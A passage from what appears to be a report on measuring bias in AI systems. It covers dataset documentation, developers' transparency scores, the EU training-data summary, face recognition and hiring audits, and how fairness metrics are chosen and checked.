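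Nguyen and Ploeger propose applying the validity checks of measurement theory to diversity measures. For example, a researcher could calculate a measure for two text collections already known to differ in diversity and check whether the scores differ. A measure of dialect diversity should also cover more than a few major dialects. Nguyen and Ploeger want researchers to consider more carefully who wrote and labelled the text, because collections tend to over-represent standard varieties of a language and models then perform worse on other varieties.

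They also make a practical objection to diversity scores based on similarity. A low score shows that the texts are alike but not what is missing, so a developer would not know what to collect next. A table of the number of posts in each dialect would be more useful for that. They caution against maximising a diversity score, since irrelevant text would raise it too. Their paper is a proposal, and they did not test any measures.

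### What a datasheet asks for

A datasheet is meant to record the facts that these scores leave out. Gebru and colleagues drew up questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Some of the questions directly concern bias. Creators have to state whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how they checked that it was representative. They also have to explain whether people who consented to the use of their data can later withdraw that consent.

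A datasheet for the hiring tool would show that the labels were managers' ratings, but not whether the managers were fair. A datasheet can also be incomplete. Segment Anything's datasheet lacked information about the photographers' instructions, and nobody outside Meta could supply it.

Many developers do not publish even basic documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large analysis of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 44.2% of the models had a model card, a short document describing the model, and the cards varied widely in structure and content. Most users would look there for information about training data, although a model card is not a datasheet.

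This is partly because documentation takes time and brings little reward. Zhao and colleagues note that leading conferences have tended to value new models over new datasets, and that popular older datasets lack documentation that someone would have to reconstruct.

### What large AI companies disclose

The datasets in Zhao and colleagues' review date from 2022 or earlier, and academic researchers made many of them. The main evidence on the companies behind the best-known chatbots is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scores 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses, on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquired its data, including the main sources, the instructions to people who wrote or labelled examples, and those workers'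 pay, location and protections. Five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can examine or recreate it.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
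| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the properties of their data. Companies have reasons for secrecy, including copyright lawsuits over training data and a wish to protect trade secrets. But IBM answered every question, so at least some commercial developers can disclose this information.

It is harder to tell whether companies have become more secretive. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had made the index stricter, keeping only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and replacing 55 with new ones. The drop in participation is a clearer sign. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Training data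 was among the weakest areas in all three editions, so there is no sign of improvement there. The 2025 scores cover models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

A developer could get a perfect score without disclosing much of what a process metric for bias requires. The data questions don't cover what share of the text is by or about women, or who the annotators were beyond where they live and how they are paid. The index also gives points for disclosure rather than good practice, so a company that revealed it paid its annotators very little would get the same point as one that revealed it paid them well.

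### The European template

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models, its term for much the same thing, to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the mandatory template, which has three parts:

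1. General information, such as the developer's name, the types of content (text, images, audio or video) and the approximate amount of each.
2. Sources, including large public datasets, private datasets, users' conversations and text produced by other models. For material taken from the web, developers must list the top 10% of the sites they used. Small companies may list 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer.
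3. Processing, such as how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal content.

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary is partly meant to help companies that build products on a model judge how diverse its data are and guard against discrimination. But to protect trade secrets, the template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of content by choosing one of three very broad ranges. Without exact shares, nobody can calculate even a simple measure of diversity such as the Gini-Simpson index. A company building a hiring tool on a chatbot could learn that the chatbot's developer used a certain forum, but not whether the forum supplied a thousandth or a tenth of the text.

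In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found four, all from smaller developers or open projects. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but it was not labelled as the required summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement was still about seven months away, so the search shows how little the large companies did voluntarily before they could be fined.

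Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points. The document for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft's answer in it to a question about public training data was that the company follows the relevant laws on personal information. One person scored each document and another checked the scores, so the second opinion was not independent.

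A high score means that a developer filled in the template well, but a reader may still learn little about diversity. Bria, an image model whose developer used only licensed pictures, scored 87% for transparency, partly because the template requires few details about licensed data. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional comment field to explain that they had included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken by minorities in Poland. This may be the most useful fact about diversity in the five documents.

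### Consent and privacy

Developers can more easily record who is in a dataset if they ask the people in it, but many developers of face datasets did not. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of annotations for about a million photographs, to help make face recognition work equally well for everyone. The photographs came from Flickr, where the photographers had licensed them for reuse, but IBM had not asked the people pictured. Illinois residents later sued IBM under a state law that requires businesses to get a person's consent before collecting measurements of their face.

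Asking people does not guarantee that they give meaningful consent. Also in 2019, Google was paying people for face scans so that its phones would recognise darker skin more reliably. The New York Daily News reported that contractors had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta, offered them $5 gift cards and misled some of them about what they were agreeing to. Google suspended the project. These scans would have counted as an improvement if the data were judged only by the number of faces of each skin tone.

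Some developers avoid the problem by blurring faces or leaving people out. Meta blurred the faces in Segment Anything, and PASS, another dataset in Zhao and colleagues' review, contains no people. This protects privacy, but researchers can't use these datasets to test whether face recognition works equally well for women and men.

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang, who had worked on the review of 135 datasets, helped create it. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, agreed to this use of their pictures and can withdraw them later. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so researchers do not have to guess these from their faces.

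FHIBE's main limitation is its size, with an average of about 24 people per country. If a program worked for 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, so the dataset is better suited to comparing large groups, such as women and men, than individual countries. It is also mainly for testing. Developers can use it to calculate outcome metrics, but they need far more pictures for training, and getting consent for millions of photographs would cost much more. The dataset can also change as people withdraw, so anyone who reports a score on FHIBE needs to record which version they used.

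## Audits of deployed systems

Companies disclose so little about their data and methods that most public evidence of bias in commercial AI comes from audits, in which someone other than the developer examines how a finished system behaves. Auditors work in one of two ways.

Auditors can test a system from outside, without the developer's cooperation, by submitting inputs such as photographs or CVs and comparing the outputs for different groups. Because they choose the inputs, they can change one detail at a time. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's name and the system consistently accepts one and rejects the other, the name must have made the difference. But inputs chosen for a test may not resemble the ones the system handles in use.

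Other auditors obtain an organisation's records and analyse decisions about real people, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores and as is common under New York City's rules on hiring tools. Unlike outside testers, they can find out what later happened to those people. But real people differ in many ways, so a gap between groups is harder to explain.

### Gender Shades

The best-known outside test, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It first checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A US government collection of 500 people, one of the two, included only about 22 darker-skinned women, too few to show much about how well a program works for them.

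They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen because many of their members were women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

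| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus precision. But its numbers fit together only if they are the share of each group that a program misclassified, so it seems to have swapped two labels.)

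The programs classified about 88% to 94% of the faces correctly overall, so a customer who saw only that figure would have had no warning of the problem. Breaking the results down by sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated it.

Differences between countries' photographs do not explain the whole gap in error rates. To check whether the African portraits were of lower quality, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. On these, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

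The outputs could not show why the programs failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have contained too few people with certain face shapes or styles of appearance, but none of the companies said in their documentation what data they had used.

All three companies released new versions of their programs within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs on the same portraits in August 2018. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The difference suggests that bad publicity prompted the improvements, although Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results for comparison. The first audit's portraits were also available to download, so companies could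 have tuned their programs to them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes Microsoft's improvement to more balanced training data. An outside test cannot confirm this, because a new version of a program may differ from the old one in many ways.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people. It could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead the police to the wrong suspect.

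In 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million photographs from US government databases. Many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some programs developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces. Phillips and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2011, when Western and Asian programs each tended to do better on faces from their own region.

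Patrick Grother, the NIST report's main author, called the exception an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce fairer results, but NIST had not studied causes. A developer's country only roughly indicates whose faces are in its training data, and developers in different countries may also use different designs or test their programs on different people before release. Controlled experiments that varied the training faces have given inconsistent results. Groups with equal numbers of faces in a training set can still differ in other ways. Researchers found that in one set with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures.

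NIST still runs these tests. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each program's threshold so that the overall false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results from March 2025:

- For the ten best programs, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.
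- It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.
- The best program wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Before rounding, the ratio was 358.

Newer figures are similar. In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gave a 2023 program's rates as one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. He also noted that some Chinese programs have low rates for Chinese faces, the same exception as in 2019.

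The most extreme ratios are uncertain because they compare small groups, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds noise. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, but the cameras used and the share of mislabelled photographs may also vary by country. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups in practice was only about 1.5 to 1. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but he may have seen data that outsiders have not.

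Some companies have narrowed their gaps over several versions, so large gaps are not inevitable, though other companies' gaps have stayed the same or grown. But companies keep their training data secret, so other developers cannot find out what the successful ones changed. The same chief scientist said that NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce gaps. His staff could combine those results, an outcome metric, with their knowledge of how they had built the program.

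### From a program to its use

A program's error rates do not determine how many people it harms, because that also depends on who is in the database and whom the police search for. Grother gives a formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database produces a false match. When the false positive rate is low, this is roughly

chance of a false match = number of photographs in the database × false positive rate

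In his example, a database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The program wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs within the first group, one in 10 million within the second, and no pairs across the two. A search for someone from the first group then has about a 20% chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8% for someone from the second. If the police search for 1,000 people from each group, they can expect about 200 false matches in the first and 8 in the second. The false positive rates differ by a factor of 100, but the numbers of false matches differ by a factor of only 25, because the database contains four times as many people from the second group. An auditor who tests only the program, without knowing who is in the database, cannot calculate how many false matches each group will face.

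British police run about 25,000 searches a month on a database of about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. It used two thresholds for facial similarity.

At the lower threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and most volunteers supplied several photographs, so a few easily confused faces could account for much of the 9.9%.

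At the higher threshold, the software made no false matches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with nearly all of them when the researchers applied no threshold. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people, so the stricter setting removed the gap in false matches but left a gap in missed matches. The two errors harm different people, since a false match can bring suspicion on someone whose photograph is in the database, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

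The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software found more than 99% of true matches at the setting the police used, so they were not using the stricter one. This was because the police had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Testing the software could not have uncovered that decision.

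The software was also old. The company had released this version in 2020 and updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office responded to the test by buying a new program, which it said the police could use at settings with no significant gaps between groups. It also pointed out that trained staff check every match. Human checks may not help much, though, because people tend to struggle with the same difficult faces as the software and are usually worse at recognising faces of other races.

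### A health score that predicted cost

The best example of an audit with inside access is the one Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019 on the hospital program that used medical costs to measure need. They had the records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. According to industry estimates summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, hospitals and insurers apply programs of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

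The score looked fair when judged by cost because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, the program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. To see how it could still be biased, suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient's care costs $10,000 a year and the Black patient's costs $7,000 because he has more trouble getting treatment. A perfect prediction of cost would give the Black patient a lower score, and an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would find no error.

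Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias when they used direct measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses, instead of cost. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged for extra help. That share would have been 46.5% if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally ill, a figure also reported in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

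An auditor who compared selection rates under the four-fifths rule would have wrongly suspected bias against white patients. Black people were 12.3% of the patients but 17.7% of those flagged, so white patients' selection rate was about 0.65 of Black patients' rate, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. An outside tester who submitted two invented patients with identical records and different races might have found nothing, because the unfairness lay in how much care real patients had received before anyone calculated a score.

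This is a strong example of the value of a process record. Someone who knew only that the label was cost could have foreseen the problem and proposed the remedy, which was to predict something closer to medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits the audit with showing that this change can make such a program both more accurate and fairer. But the researchers could not have measured the size of the bias from the label alone. They needed health records that neither the public nor most of the program's users could see.

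The audit covered one program at one hospital. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limit. Other hospitals may have different spending gaps or use the score differently.

Doctors would have had trouble noticing the bias because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives another example, a sepsis detection program that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. That test did not compare groups, but it shows how long a serious fault can go unnoticed when nobody collects the results.

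### Language models as recruiters

Economists have long tested employers by sending them applications that differ only in the name. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively white names got a positive response 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the test on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history but different names. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for gender.

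Only pairs that get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

It gave the same answer to both applicants in the other 94% of pairs. The results for four of the models show how much they varied:

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
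|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

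Other audits have found bias in the more familiar direction. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) summarises a 2024 audit in which Wilson and Caliskan found that language models used to screen CVs reproduced many of the race and gender gaps of older hiring software. Born and colleagues' study of salary advice, which included recent models, also found bias in favour of men.

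The audits' results differ partly because they tested different models. Even two Meta models differed. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names, at 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap. The audits also measured different behaviors. A model could invite more women to interviews and still advise them to ask for less money, so Gao and colleagues' results do not contradict Born and colleagues'.

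The choice of names matters because a name can suggest social class or age as well as race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a test with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats the names as signals, not as evidence of who someone is. It also examines models' summaries of applicants. A test that records only the final yes or no would miss a summary that makes one applicant sound less impressive to a human recruiter.

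Gao and colleagues suggest that later training, intended to improve models' behaviour, first pushed the models towards favouring minority applicants and then towards neutrality. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, because they had only one model from 2023 and models from different years differ in much more than this stage of training. A developer could test this by running the same pairs through copies of a model saved before and after each stage. Outsiders usually cannot, because companies seldom release those copies.

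A hiring product also differs from the language model it uses. An employer may add its own instructions, combine the model with other software and have recruiters overrule it. Gao and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which an employer might leave on. Their audit is good evidence that names can change these models' answers, but weaker evidence about how many real applicants lose interviews as a result.

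### What auditors cannot see from outside

Disputes about outside tests are often about the settings used. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition program and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, a disproportionate number of them people of colour, with arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of people in the ACLU's database could have affected the results. The ACLU answered that a default setting this inaccurate was dangerous in itself. More tests could not settle which threshold to judge the program by, because that depended on how police forces were using it, which could be learned only from their records.

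NIST's tests have the same limit. Developers choose whether to submit programs, and NIST tests the submitted program, not the finished product. NIST uses fairly good photographs, while the police may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. It also does not use companies' own databases, so it cannot detect bias that comes from those databases.

At Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, the harm came partly from how the company used face recognition. It used it to look for shoplifters, mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods, and staff confronted innocent customers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal regulators found that the company had not tested the program's accuracy, enforced photo quality standards or properly trained its staff. The regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Testing the program alone might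 have shown a higher false positive rate for some groups, but not where Rite Aid had installed the cameras.

Like other output tests, these audits find only the harms someone thought to look for. Gender Shades does not show how the programs treated transgender people, and Gao and colleagues' audit does not measure bias against older or disabled applicants. Inside access helps with this only if the organisation has recorded the relevant characteristic.

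### Whether outcome audits are harder to fake

One argument for relying on outcome audits is that they are harder for a developer to fake than process reports. A company can call its data diverse and its oversight thorough, and a reader who cannot see the data has to trust the company. It can get a low error rate on an independent test only if its program gets the answers right. NIST keeps its test photographs private and uses over a billion pairs to measure false positives, so a developer is especially unlikely to be able to tune a program to the test.

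The argument is sound for a test like NIST's, but many audits offer less protection. A developer can tune its program to a public set of test items, submit a better version than the one it sells, or decline to take part. It can also improve results for only the groups that auditors compare. When auditors have inside access, the company often supplies the records and could leave out unfavorable ones.

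Process reports are easy to fake mainly because few people check them. An auditor with access to the training data can count the women in it and compare the labels with the original files. A hospital that claimed to predict medical need would have trouble hiding from that auditor that its model was trained on costs instead. Both process and outcome metrics are hard to fake when an independent person has the access to check them.

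## How fairness metrics are chosen in practice and how the choice is checked

Even an auditor with full access to a system has to choose which metric to calculate, and that choice can change the verdict. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (2024), Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders trained a simple model on 1994 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged its predictions by New York City's rule for hiring tools and by the demonstrations of two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas. The table gives some of their results, with the selection rate being the share of a group that the model predicted to earn more than $50,000.

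| Criteria | Measure | Women and men | Non-white and white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in selection rates | 15.8 points (bias) | 7.2 points (no bias) |
| AI Fairness 360 | Ratio of selection rates | 2.85 (bias) | 1.56 (bias) |
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in true positive rates | 5.2 points (no bias) | 1.2 points (no bias) |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false positive rates | 0.33 (bias) | 0.70 (bias) |
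| Aequitas | Ratio of shares missed | 1.12 (no bias) | 1.03 (no bias) |
| New York City | Impact ratio | 0.37 (bias) | 0.61 (bias) |

The toolkit's first two verdicts on race contradict each other, although both compare the same selection rates. The model selected about 20% of white people and 13% of non-white people. The difference between these rates is within the toolkit's limits, but their ratio is not.

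Galdon Clavell and colleagues also claim that such tools can end up approving unfair systems. Their results support this claim less strongly, because both toolkits and the city's rule detected the gap in selection rates when they measured it as a ratio. Two of the three researchers worked for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm whose method they included in the comparison. That method added checks on the data, which are process metrics. White people and men were overrepresented in the data relative to the 2020 census, and the gap between men and women was 19 points in the labels, larger than in the model's predictions. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the data without an explanation for the gap in the labels. But men did earn more than women in 1994, so that gap does not show that the labels were wrong.

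### How developers and researchers choose

Two older studies describe practitioners' experience of choosing fairness metrics in companies. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Many lacked the demographic data that most fairness metrics require, and they wanted guidance specific to their kind of product. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*. The teams had trouble choosing metrics and deciding which groups to compare. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalised groups.

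Academic researchers rarely justify their choice either. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, reviewed 312 articles published between 2015 and early 2025 that studied the fairness of predictive algorithms using real data. The articles used 144 different metrics, and the median article used three. They defended their choices as follows:

- 235 articles (75%) cited earlier work that had used the metric, without showing that it suited the new case.
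- 32 (10%) gave a plausible argument but no evidence.
- 15 (5%) gave evidence that the metric was valid for their case.
- 11 (4%) were repeating an earlier study.

None of the 312 articles in the review reported consulting people whom the algorithm judged, and two consulted people who used it. Only eight compared the algorithm with human decisions, although the people who would otherwise decide are often biased too. The review covers published articles, so it cannot show how companies choose fairness metrics. Some researchers may also have had good reasons for their choices that they did not publish.

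Toolkits make fairness metrics easy to calculate, but choosing among them is still hard. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report in *Aequitas* that data scientists and policymakers tried their toolkit on real projects before its release. Both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which ones fitted the problem. Putman and colleagues report a worry that offering many metrics also helps companies with "fairness washing", or publishing only the metrics on which an algorithm does well. In the census example, a developer could report three passes on race from AI Fairness 360 and leave out the one failure.

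### When demographic data are missing

A developer cannot calculate any of these metrics without knowing which group each person belongs to. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assumed that the operator of a live system would not record race or sex, so they ran the two toolkits only on the training data. They made an exception for New York City's rule, which requires that information. Leslie and colleagues warn that demographic data are often unavailable or unreliable, and that identifying people's characteristics can introduce further bias.

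Fairness metrics can also be inaccurate when only some people report their group. Suppose all the applicants in group A of the original hiring tool state their group, but only 200 of the 500 in group B do. The tool selects 60 of those 200 and 60 of the other 300. The employer would measure a selection rate of 30% for group B when the real rate is 24%, and an impact ratio of 0.60 instead of 0.48. An employer can reduce this error by finding out why people don't answer, or by surveying a smaller random sample and following up until nearly everyone has replied.

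Auditors who test a tool with invented applicants do not need anyone's demographic data. But they cannot learn how many qualified people from each group the tool rejects, because invented applicants have no real qualifications.

### Choosing a metric step by step

Developers can combine the available guidance into a procedure with six steps.

1. **Name the decision and the people it affects.** *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, recommends a matrix with stakeholders along one side and their concerns along the other. The developers ask each group about its legal and ethical worries, then use colours to mark the most serious.
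2. **Decide which error harms whom.** Saleiro and colleagues worked with policymakers to design a "fairness tree", a chart of questions that lead to a metric. One question is whether the decision will help or hurt the people selected. If it helps them, as an offer of housing assistance does, the main harm falls on people whom the system misses. If it hurts them, as an inspection that ends in a fine does, the main harm falls on people whom it flags wrongly.
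3. **Check whether the label can be trusted.** The developers ask who recorded it and whether those people would have recorded the same facts for every group. If not, they need a better label or a metric that does not use one.
4. **Pick the metric.** It should count the harm from step 2 among the people who are exposed to it.
5. **Set a threshold before seeing the results.** By default, the developers of a tool might accept any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, which Saleiro and colleagues give as an example based on the four-fifths rule. The slides add that a target can be absolute or relative, and that it can become stricter over time.
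6. **Record the choice.** Leslie and colleagues propose a "fairness position statement", which explains in plain language which metrics a team chose and why. The team publishes it so that the people affected can review it. If the statement is dated and also lists the rejected metrics, readers can check that the team did not pick a metric after seeing which ones the system passed.

An American legal settlement over how Meta displayed housing advertisements uses a metric that compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually saw it. The metric is the earth mover's distance, the smallest share of people who would have to move between categories for the two distributions to match. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual audience, the distance is 0.1. The settlement's targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks the results.

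Under the procedure in the slides, if outcomes differ greatly between groups, the parties also negotiate over whether a legitimate factor explains the gap. If one does, they adjust for it and measure again. A company could misuse this step by proposing one factor after another until the gap disappears. Requiring the company to list legitimate factors in advance would make this harder.

### Where the fairness tree can mislead

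Developers should test a metric before relying on it, as an example from Saleiro and colleagues shows. An American city wanted to offer extra support to the 150 people, out of about 400,000 candidates, who were most likely to come back into contact with the criminal justice system within six months. Support helps the people selected, so the fairness tree leads to metrics for missed cases. But 4.4% of the candidates, or about 17,600 people, could be expected to return. Even a perfect list of 150 would miss more than 99% of them, so the share missed would be almost the same for every group.

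The researchers therefore used the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who did return. It was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6, which they described as a disparity in the model. However, the city selected so few people that each group's false omission rate was nearly identical to its base rate, the share of the whole group who returned. The rates would have been almost the same if the city had selected nobody, so their ratio mainly reflects how often people in each group returned and is weak evidence about the model.

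A more informative comparison is between the number of places and the need for them. The model selected 0.055% of Black people and 0.028% of white people, which is about 1.0 place for every 100 Black people who returned and 0.8 for every 100 white people who returned. Relative to need, Black people therefore did not get fewer places than white people.

A second example, from an HIV clinic, shows how an improvement for everyone can look like a reduction in bias. The clinic wanted to identify patients likely to drop out of care. Of the patients not flagged by a set of rules that imitated clinicians' judgment, 10% of men and 6.4% of women dropped out. With a machine-learning model, the figures fell to 8.9% and 5.7%. Saleiro and colleagues call the model less biased, but the men's rate was 1.56 times the women's in both cases.

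### Cancer screening and fraud detection

The best fairness metric for one tool can lead to the wrong conclusion about another. For example, suppose one tool selects people for a follow-up cancer test and another selects benefit claims for investigation. In the invented figures below, each tool has assessed 10,000 people from each of two groups.

| | Cancer tool, group A | Cancer tool, group B | Fraud tool, group A | Fraud tool, group B |
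|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with cancer, or committing fraud | 100 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 910 | 970 | 100 | 300 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 9.2% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 9% | 3% | 50% | 33% |
| False omission rate | 0.11% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A case the cancer tool misses can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another test, so the developers should compare true positive rates. The tool misses 10% of cancers in group A and 25% in group B. Several other metrics would not have shown this gap. The tool flags 10% of each group, its false positive rates are similar, and its false omission rates are equal because cancer is rarer in group B.

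The threshold needs equal care, because the same 15-point gap can pass or fail depending on which rates are compared. The ratio of the true positive rates is 0.83, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.25, but the ratio of the shares missed is 2.5, which is far outside it. The second ratio measures the harm directly. The gap also has a margin of error of almost 15 points because group B had only 40 cases, so the developers would need more patients with cancer to be confident about the gap's size. They should also limit false positives, since a tool could find every cancer by flagging everyone.

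The labels may be less reliable for group B. If the tool misses a cancer, the cancer enters the records only if someone finds it later. Suppose people in group B see doctors less often, and the tool missed ten more cancers that never entered the records. The actual true positive rate for group B would then be 30 out of 50, or 60%.

A fraud investigation can delay an honest family's benefits, so the fraud tool's developers should compare false positive rates. An honest claimant from group B is three times as likely to face an investigation as one from group A. A developer who reused the cancer tool's metric, the true positive rate, would see 50% for group A and 75% for group B and might conclude that the tool worked better for group B. Precision is also useful to investigators, because it shows that two thirds of the people flagged in group B are honest.

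A benefits agency learns of fraud mainly by investigating, so a group it investigates more will have more recorded fraud. It could get fairer labels by also investigating a small random sample of claims from every group. This would put some honest people through an investigation but spread that burden evenly. In its position statement, the agency could explain that it compared false positive rates because wrongful investigations do the most harm. It could add that it rejected equal investigation rates because they would not protect honest claimants if the tool flagged the wrong people in one group.

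### Checking the choice

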